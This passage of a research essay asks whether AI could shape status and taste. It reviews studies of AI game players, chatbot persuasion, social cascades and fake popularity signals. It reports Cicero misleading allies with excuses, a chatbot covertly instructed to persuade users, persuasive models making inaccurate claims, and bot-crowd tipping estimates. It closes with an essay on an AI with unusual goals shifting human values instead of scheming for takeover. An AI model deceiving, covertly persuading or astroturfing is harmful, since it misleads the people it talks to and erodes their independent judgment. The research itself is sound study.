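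*Fashion and art cycles are driven by counter-dominance signals of elite competition* (2019) tested theories of fashion against data on the popularity and instrumentation of music styles. One theory is that the next dominant style is a random choice from the currently unpopular ones. The paper favours another, in which a rival elite adopts a style whose instruments contrast strongly with those of the current leaders. If that is right, a desire to be different makes the next fashion easier to predict, because it rules out most of the alternatives. But knowing the likely direction of a change isn't enough to predict when it will happen or which musicians will benefit.

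The language models in Eriksson and colleagues' study could barely predict which way social norms had changed, so current systems may not exploit such patterns well. The formal models imply only that some learnable patterns exist.

### Games of negotiation and alliance

In games of alliance, players react to promises and betrayals as well as to predictions and strategies. In Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War, seven players negotiate in private, make promises they are free to break, and then reveal their moves at the same time.

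In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with a system for planning moves. Meta AI reports that Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people and scored more than twice their average. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The developers did not tell the players that one of their opponents was an AI, partly because people behave differently towards machines. The games therefore don't show how Cicero would have done against people who knew they were playing an AI and could adjust.

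Cicero also won more by planning than by talking. In a later series of 24 games against people, researchers found that it still communicated less well than the human players (USC Viterbi, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, 2024).

In Dharna and colleagues' collection, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player involved in Cicero's development, reports that Cicero often sent nothing when it was about to attack an ally, because its messages had to match its plans. If it still needed a player it had just annoyed, it might apologise for not having seen their message in time. Players often forgave it if it had not already used that excuse on them.

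Meta's other system, Diplodocus, played a version of the game without messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes a 200-game tournament between two Diplodocus agents and 62 people. Both agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Zijlstra recalls a game where Diplodocus invaded his territory, then made a series of pointless supporting moves that seemed to offer an alliance. When he relaxed his defences, it attacked. He later adapted by copying some of its methods, and matched its performance for much of one tournament.

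Machines have recently become much better at reading hidden intentions when no conversation is involved. In Stratego, each player hides the identity of their pieces. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system, Ataraxos, plays far better than any human and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Ataraxos uses a second neural network to estimate what the hidden pieces are. Although the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer had every reason to be unpredictable, Ataraxos beat him by 15 games to 1, with four draws (Slashdot, *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego*, 2026).

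General-purpose language models are less impressive as negotiators. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models bargain with each other over deals with several terms. When the researchers told a model what the other side wanted, it used the information accurately in its reasoning but did not reliably get a better deal. It often conceded what the other side valued without asking for enough in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.

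Models may also be too agreeable. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a comparison in which groups of people and groups of models created about the same total value in a bargaining game. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people conceded less and had more of their proposals refused.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary language models can play the full game of Diplomacy without special training, and that larger ones do best. The models played each other, so the result doesn't show how they would do against people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that human players who discussed moves, built rapport or apologised more tended to gain more territory in that year of the game, though the correlations were modest,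 at 0.24 or less. Language models used a different mix of tactics from people, but training them on human games made their tactics more like people's.

*CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer agent designed for face-to-face play of Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The agent watches video of the other players' expressions and gestures, and speaks through an animated face. It won 70% of its games against a simpler agent based on a model from the same family, and 60% against one based on GPT-4o. The paper also reports that the agent improved the interaction in trials with human players, but the win rates come from games between AI agents.

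In the most lopsided recent result, humans won 88.4% of 698 games of alliance and betrayal against models that included Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS, according to a summary in FeedBagel's *Humans Win 88.4% of Betrayal Games Against AI in Comparative Study*. The models aimed 86% of their attacks at one another, so the human could wait and then beat the weakened survivors without having to be unpredictable. Neither of the named models was among the strongest of late 2026, and developers could presumably train a model not to ignore the human, so this strategy may not keep working.

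## Changing one person's opinion through conversation

A publisher who cannot predict how a judge will vote might use a chatbot to persuade her. If the chatbot convinces her to favour one of the 120 novels, her vote becomes easier to predict, although she still casts it freely. Most experiments on this kind of persuasion are about politics, where researchers can ask people about a policy or candidate before and after a conversation.

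### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with very good human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers published their plans for each experiment before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

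In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or an AI, and the researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers counted only shifts beyond those in the control group.

One group of human persuaders had come top in an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose which policies to argue about, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The AI models, which included versions of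 Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, shifted opinions by about 13 points on average, more than any of the human groups.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
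| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, even the most persuasive human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The coaching was meant to close the gap. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and looked up what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect on people's opinions rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

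The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI about 21p more. Measuring donations matters because a changed opinion does not reliably lead to changed behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on behaviour. In one of its experiments, giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. In the charity experiment, the researchers therefore had the AI explain what a donation would achieve. A publisher would face the same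 difficulty, since a reader who comes to rate a novelist more highly may still not buy her book.

Conversation with an AI also changes opinions more than advertising does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, a conversation with an AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video of under a minute raised it by 13.5. When the AI argued against a higher minimum wage, it shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The 5.9 figure is less certain because the video failed to load, so the researchers used an adjusted result from an earlier study. The conversations also took much longer than the videos, so the comparison does not show that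 AI persuades more per minute.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model in their second experiment, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 was the least, at 11.8. A similar study a year earlier, using an older Claude model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasiveness.

### Why AI persuades

The AI models in the 2026 experiments wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. So Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI that had to write messages of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before sending each one. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

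The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between people and AI. AI therefore seems to be more persuasive mainly because it fits more information into the same conversation, not because it understands the listener especially well. But the experiment changed speed, length and number of claims together, so it cannot completely separate their effects.

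An earlier and larger study had pointed to the same explanation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant:

- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
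- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were about the same size but had different later training. They differed by 3.5 points.
- **Choosing among replies.** The researchers trained a model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, then had it pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial one.
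- **Instructions.** Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values made it less persuasive.
- **Personal information.** Fitting the argument to the participant added less than half a point on average.

The last result casts doubt on the common idea that AI will persuade people by tailoring its message to each of them. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages. So the difficulty of using digital twins to predict how one person differs from the average may not be much of an obstacle to persuasion. For example, a chatbot could give all five prize judges the same well-informed case for a novel.

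Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages either. But in the UK study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so they could include far more information than the short message.

In 2025, the researchers could only suggest that AI "could exceed the persuasiveness of even elite human persuaders", because they had not compared it with any. The 2026 experiments made that comparison and showed conclusively that AI is more persuasive in text conversations between strangers.

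Persuasive models were also less accurate. In the UK study, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the proportion fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points (26.5 among people who initially disagreed) and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

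The evidence suggests that the false claims are not what makes the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also took part, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model that makes very many claims may run out of reliable ones.

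In the 2026 experiments, people who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up. Even having a reason to get the answer right doesn't fully protect people. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz players competed for accuracy bonuses while a chat partner argued for a right or wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than paid humans in both cases, and players who listened to its wrong answers earned less. A prize judge who wants to pick the best book might be misled in the same way.

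The information-based explanation has at least one serious exception. Chen and colleagues gave their models the same instruction to use facts and evidence, which made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. In their conversations, changes of opinion were most strongly associated with urging people to do something, such as call their state representative, and had almost no association with citing sources and numbers. These are only correlations, and an AI may suggest a phone call because the person already seems convinced. Still, the best approach evidently differs between models, and emphasising facts does not always work best.

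### Opinions of people

Status depends on what people think of a person, so experiments on political candidates are more relevant to it than experiments on the minimum wage. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

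*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the AI's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. People who had favoured the other candidate moved the most. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes this as about four times the average effect of the advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020.

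A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* pointed out, in a report *Nature* published with the paper, that a small shift may mean little, because someone who moves from 100 to 98 will vote as before. But Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day, and some changed their answer. The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate after talking to the AI arguing for that candidate than after talking to the AI arguing for the rival.

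| Election | Candidate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Here too, facts made the AI more persuasive in at least one case. The AI supporting Poilievre raised his share of intended votes by 7.2 points in its normal form, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence.

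Harris and Trump were a hard test because nearly every American already had an opinion of them. When the same researchers tried a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, opinions moved by more than 10 points. A first-time novelist is probably more like the ballot measure, since most readers have no opinion of her to defend. An AI might therefore build an unknown writer's reputation more easily than it could damage a famous one's.

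However, people often vote for a candidate they do not admire because they like the policies or dislike the opponent. Vargiu and Nai report that the AI was more persuasive when it discussed a candidate's policies than their personality. Much of the change may therefore have happened without people admiring the candidate more. A more direct test of esteem would measure how much people respect a novelist before and after a conversation, and whether they later seek out her work or defer to her opinions.

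### When nobody has to listen

Nearly all of these results come from people whom researchers paid to discuss a chosen subject, whereas ordinary chatbot users can change the subject or close the window. In the election experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot similar to the commercial ones and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used a normal version, and some of these had a single, openly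 persuasive conversation at the end.

The secret campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved 21% of the votes and the secret campaign about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

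The main problem was that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also short. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the normal version and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

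Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. A company might change opinions more by training its model to persuade instead of just adding an instruction. A chatbot may also have more chances to influence opinions about books, because people ask what to read next.

But very few people decide a prize, so a publisher needs only three votes out of five to change the result. A judge who chose to discuss the shortlist with a chatbot would be having the kind of long, attentive conversation in which AI is most persuasive. The field experiment is therefore more reassuring about mass persuasion than about a small panel whose members use chatbots in their work.

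The judge's friends would still have some advantages. The human persuaders in the 2026 experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to, and could communicate only by text. An editor whom the judge has trusted for 20 years might be harder to beat, especially in person. Hackenburg and colleagues mention studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, but these don't show how an AI would do against a trusted friend.

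### How long it lasts, and what rivals do

The effect of AI persuasion fades over months. In the 2025 UK study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and about a third remained in the American election experiment. The 2026 researchers followed up with 2,782 of their participants after five to ten months. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. A second chance to donate to Save the Children, about four and a half months after the first, showed no remaining effect from either AI or human persuaders.

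How much this matters depends on what the persuader wants. Voting for the novel prize takes place on one day, so a publisher could time the conversation for shortly before it. A novelist's reputation has to last for years, so one conversation would contribute little to it. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that for future research. The eight-week campaign showed no clear sign of a growing effect, though its messages were too brief and infrequent to be a good test of repeated long conversations.

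Rivals can use AI too. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris AI and the pro-Trump AI each moved people toward its candidate, but each participant heard from only one of them. Someone who heard from both might end up roughly where they started. If every publisher had an equally persuasive chatbot and every judge listened to all of them, no publisher would gain an advantage, just as neither novelist gained one when both paid for help.

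Opposing persuaders may not fully cancel each other out. A judge may hear only one side, or one side may have more to say for its book. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that if everyone depends on the same few models, influence could pass to the companies that supply them, since those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. For example, a company whose model would not praise one publisher's novels could tilt the contest even if every publisher paid the same price for access. The experiments did not demonstrate this effect, but it is a possible way to gain influence without one side having a better persuader.

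### Opinions and values

These experiments mostly changed what people thought about a particular policy, candidate or charity. Such a change may leave a person's values as they were. Someone who cares about low-paid workers might support a higher minimum wage, hear evidence that those workers would lose their jobs, and turn against it because they still care about them. If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, many of the changes are probably like this.

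The distinction applies to novels too. A chatbot might tell a judge that a book she found clumsy imitates a form of oral storytelling, and she might then admire it by the standard she already used. To convince her that originality, which she has valued all her life, is not important in a novel, the chatbot would have to change that standard. The UK study found weak results for appeals to moral values, but such appeals usually work with values the listener already holds, so the study does not settle whether AI could change a person's values.

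However, a machine may not need to change anyone's values to win the prize. Five judges could keep the same standards and still choose a different book because of what a chatbot told them. Defenders of the claim who rely on people's freedom to change their standards have not ruled this out. Changing the standards would probably take more than one conversation, since people learn what to admire partly from one another.

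## Changing a group's rankings and conventions

People decide whom to admire partly by watching whom others admire. A dinner guest who finds a famous novelist dull may still speak of her with respect because everyone else at the table seems to, and some of them may privately find her dull too. Her status depends on what readers think other readers think of her. An AI that changed those beliefs could change a whole ranking without first persuading each reader to change their own opinion.

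### How one person can tip a crowd

The classic model of this process comes from sociology. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. In its example, 100 people are milling around in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

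If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but the riot ends there because nobody else will join after seeing only one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter suggests that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a troublemaker watched by solid citizens. He calls it hazardous to infer what individuals want from what the group does. Similarly, if 100 readers praise a novel, most of them may love it, or most may have waited until praising it seemed safe.

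In general, if a share *r* of the group has joined, the share at the next step is *F*(*r*), where *F*(*x*) is the proportion of people whose threshold is *x* or less. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. A persuader can change where it stops by lowering somebody's threshold, but faking a participant may be easier. If one convincing impostor joins the stalled crowd, the two people with threshold 2 see two rioters and join, which brings in those with thresholds 3 and 4, and so on until all 100 real people are rioting.

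The persuader would have to know almost everyone's threshold to place an impostor so precisely, and current digital twins are not nearly good enough at predicting individuals. But a large group may not require such precision. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated finely balanced groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone. When people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, all the cascades did, usually within 25 rounds, because somebody eventually filled each gap by chance. Groups of 1,000 took about 10 rounds. Groups of ten stayed hard to predict, so one member's hesitation may decide the outcome in a prize jury or a small literary circle, though not among the reading public.

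### Eight histories of the same songs

Cultural history happens only once, so nobody can tell from a bestseller list how much of a book's success was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this by creating several histories. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. All the counts started from zero.

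The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who saw no counts. Quality in this sense is still human-defined value, because it is only what people choose when they cannot see one another's choices.

In all eight worlds, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than among people who saw no counts. The same song's popularity also varied quite a lot between worlds. Both effects grew in a second experiment, where the website listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them at random. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

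The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of audience, so Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about either would not have removed this unpredictability. An AI faces the same limit as a record company. But a forecaster who can watch the early downloads can make better predictions, and someone who can fake them may be able to influence which songs become popular.

The influence seems to have worked mainly by directing attention. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after trying it. A fake crowd might similarly persuade people to open a novel without making them like it. However, downloads were anonymous, and people who state their opinion of a novelist in front of friends may feel more pressure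 to agree.

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested outright deception in an experiment with 12,207 participants. After real download counts had built up, the researchers inverted the song ranking by swapping the counts of the most and least popular songs, the second and the 47th, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not come to match the inverted ranking.

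The best song recovered despite starting at the bottom of a long list. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reports downloads by the second half of participants after the swap. In one of the two inverted worlds, this group downloaded the formerly top song 75 times and the formerly bottom song 74 times. In the other, the figures were 99 and 58. The swap had given the worse song a false lead in 20 of the 24 pairs, and all 20 leads shrank before the experiment ended.

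Van de Rijt also reanalysed the original experiments, where nobody had tampered with the counts. The table gives the correlation between a song's popularity rank and its quality rank, averaged across the eight worlds. The last column shows the correlation that would have resulted if people in the second half had chosen by quality alone.

| | First half of downloads | Second half | Quality alone |
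|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in random positions | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Songs listed by popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The songs' popularity had returned almost fully to matching their quality where the website listed them in random order, but only partly where it listed the popular ones first. In one of the worlds with a ranked list, the correlation fell. There, a song that was unremarkable elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that ranked first in all seven other worlds. Van de Rijt says this could be chance, but it is also what we would expect to see if an accident had a lasting effect on the ranking.

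### A single false up-vote

Music Lab was an artificial market, but *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a working news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with one false up-vote, one false down-vote or neither. Random assignment made the three groups of comments equally good on average, so any later difference had to come from the false vote.

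The next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up. The advantage accumulated, and these comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. So the final ratings did not fully reflect quality, although an extra 25% will often be too little to lift a poor comment above a very good one.

According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, false down-votes had no significant net effect. They attracted further down-votes but even more up-votes, apparently from users correcting an unfair score. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, wondered whether the asymmetry was specific to a site whose users were generally positive.

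People seem to have changed their opinions in response to a false up-vote, as Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that it attracted a different, more generous set of voters. MIT News reported that users followed the false up-vote on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news.

If literary reputation works like the comments, inflating a novelist's standing would be easier than directly damaging a rival's. But rank is relative, so someone could still lower one novelist's rank by praising all the others.

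### When popularity returns to quality

These experiments reached different results on how long a false start lasts, and van de Rijt offers a condition that helps explain why. Suppose option A is worse than B but has taken the lead. A can keep its lead only if the next person chooses A with a probability at least as high as A's share of the choices so far. If 95% of earlier choices were for A and the next people choose it only 55% of the time, A's share falls. Later people then see a weaker lead and choose A even less often.

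A simple version shows how long this can take. Suppose 15% of people would choose A if left alone, and everyone compromises between that private taste and A's current share *s*. If they give the crowd a weight *w*, the chance that the next person chooses A is

0.15 × (1 − *w*) + *s* × *w*

With *w* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.95, this gives the 55% above. For any weight below 1, the share eventually returns to 15%, but the gap between the share and 15% shrinks only in proportion to 1/*n*^(1−*w*), where *n* is the total number of choices, real and fake. To halve the gap, *n* must grow by a factor of 4 if the weight is 0.5, and by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if it is 0.9. If a publisher starts with 100 fake votes, halving the gap therefore takes 300 real votes in the first case and about 102,000 in the second. The distortion could easily last until after a prize has been judged.

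Real people seem to give fairly little weight to the crowd's choices. Van de Rijt asked 5,068 people to make seven choices, such as between two wallpapers, two pieces of music or two film stars running for president. For most of them, the less popular option began with a false lead of about 93%, based on more than 100 invented votes. The first 100 people chose it about half the time. By the end, the better option had a majority in all seven cases.

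Older experiments had similar results. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line 37% of the time when everyone before them had given it. When one person before them gave the right answer, the rate fell to 9%. In a wine-tasting study, participants saw four false ratings that put a wine tainted with vinegar above the same wine without it, and only 17% agreed with the ratings.

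However, van de Rijt ran another version in which popularity controlled what people could choose. Each participant saw only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the computer automatically recorded it as the participant's choice. At first, 93% of predecessors had picked the leading option, so two random predecessors differed only 13% of the time and most participants had no choice. In this version, the worse option stayed on top in two of the seven cases. A company that decides which novels people come across may have more lasting power than one that fakes the reviews, and recommendation systems already make many such decisions.

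### Overturning a convention

Abandoning a convention alone usually carries a penalty, unlike ignoring a false popularity count. Once enough people have abandoned the convention, though, the rest have a reason to follow.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied how large a committed minority must be to change a group's convention. They paid groups of participants to agree on a linguistic norm and, once a group had settled on one, had a minority of confederates push for another. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, there were 10 groups of 20 participants, and the minority failed whenever it made up less than 25% of the group. The outcome changed abruptly at about 25%, and minorities that reached that size consistently overturned the norm.

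A committed quarter of a group can change the word that the other three quarters use. Suppose people meet at random. The committed minority always uses the new word, and everyone else uses whichever word at least two of their last three partners used. With a minority of 25%, about 16% of the others will have met its members at least twice in three meetings. They switch, which makes the new word more common, so more people switch. The table shows the share of a large group using the new word.

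| Round | 25% committed | 10% committed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 10% |
| 1 | 37% | 13% |
| 2 | 48% | 14% |
| 3 | 60% | 15% |
| 4 | 74% | 15% |
| 5 | 87% | 16% |

The smaller minority never gets beyond 17%. The tipping point in this example is one ninth, or about 11%. If people go by their last five partners instead of three, the tipping point rises to about 17%. If they copy the last person they met, any committed minority eventually wins.

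Centola and colleagues expect the critical size to vary with the setting, so 25% isn't a universal constant. *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) notes that earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40% of the population and argues that much smaller groups may sometimes be enough.

Language models also form and abandon conventions. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired models and had each try to choose the same name as its partner. The populations settled on shared names although no model could see the whole group, and a committed minority of models could replace an established name. The populations also sometimes favoured particular names even though the models showed no such preference when tested alone.

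### Artificial crowds

A human movement has to recruit its committed minority, and its members get bored, quarrel and change their minds. Software can run thousands of accounts that consistently promote one cause. To make up 25% of a community with a million human members, a campaign would need about 333,000 accounts that take part in conversations as often as people do. That is a large number for promoting a single novel. But a literary convention may depend on a few hundred active reviewers, in which case about 100 accounts would be enough.

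*Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025) provides some evidence that people may follow a crowd even when they suspect it is fake. In the experiment, 1,997 people played 11 rounds of a game against 20 simple bots, but only some were told that the other players were bots. In each round, whoever chose the less popular of two options earned more. The bots gradually shifted from one option to the other, and 30% of participants shifted with them and earned less as a result. Participants who knew about the bots had different beliefs about how the other players would behave, but made almost the same choices as those who did not know.

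This is weaker evidence about reviews than it might appear. The bots' choices affected what everyone earned, so players had good reason to pay attention to them even when they knew they were bots. But a review is informative only if the reviewer has read the book and has tastes the reader might share. The researchers also deliberately made it hard to see that the less popular option paid more, so some participants who followed the bots may just have been confused.

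Suspicion itself could also do damage. If readers came to believe that half of all online praise was fake, they would discount the genuine half too. An unknown novelist with 200 real admirers would then find it harder to become known, while one already praised by a trusted critic would lose much less.

Some evidence from ordinary life suggests that artificial crowds might not be very powerful. Van de Rijt summarises a study of online petitions in which people were 62% likely to sign when a petition showed fewer than 100 signatures and 67% likely when it showed more than a million. In another study, researchers gave some projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter four early donations. Those projects attracted about eight times as many further donations as projects given none, but were no more likely to reach their funding goal. In 2026, Velez and colleagues' eight-week campaign of covert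 chatbot persuasion barely changed attitudes, though the chatbot spoke to people individually rather than imitating a crowd.

All of these campaigns were small or crude, and none used accounts that could hold a conversation, remember it for months and agree with one another in different words. Such accounts could also create the unanimity that made Asch's groups so effective, but it would be hard to maintain in an open forum, where any real person could disagree.

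### The difficulty of aiming a cascade

Even a powerful fake crowd might not produce the result its owner wanted. The same push that makes a song a hit in one Music Lab world may do nothing in another. Rivals could also cancel out the advantage with fake crowds of their own, as they could with their own chatbots.

Repeated attempts can get round the first problem. If a campaign has a 5% chance of turning any given novel into a hit, and a publisher runs campaigns for 50 novels with independent outcomes, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The publisher could also watch the early results and concentrate on whichever novel was catching on. This would suit a company that just wanted to sell books, or somebody promoting a style or a belief that any of the 50 novels could carry. It would be less help to a particular novelist who wants to be the one people admire.

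### Changing a culture in the open

*Partial value takeover without world takeover*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an advanced AI with strange goals would often do better to promote its values openly than to hide them until it is strong enough to seize power, as people who worry about AI often imagine. Human tastes change a great deal anyway. People have wanted little moustaches and opera in one period and ecstatic rock and roll in another, whether or not their deeper values stayed the same.

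The essay imagines an AI that likes red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag with that pattern and attach it to a popular cause, invent a slang word for the pattern, or write about it. If the AI talked to billions of people a day, it could take the pattern's value for granted or imply that elites valued it. Implying that elites valued it would influence people's beliefs about one another, so it could affect status even if nobody privately cared for stripes.

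The essay's main argument is that changing 1% of what people value might be worth about as much to an AI as a 1% chance of controlling everything, and would be far easier for any system that is cleverer than a blogger but too weak to take over the world. If so, we should expect less scheming than many people fear and more open attempts to change human values, which might begin well before any system could seize power. Both sides would gain if people enjoyed communicating and their symbols happened to satisfy an AI's obscure tastes, so the essay doesn't assume that this would be bad. One commenter replies that much depends on how demanding the AI's values are, since it might not be satisfied until people spent all their time making stripes.

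The experiments on popularity suggest that people would drop many such fashions once the novelty wore off, as long as the alternatives remained easy to find. An assistant used by billions has more influence than someone faking download counts, because it also affects which alternatives people hear about. The experiments also measured quality by the tastes participants arrived with, and none lasted long enough to change those tastes. Over decades, people acquire their private tastes from the culture around them. The 15% in the example above could then rise to 50% or more, and popularity would have no older taste to return to.

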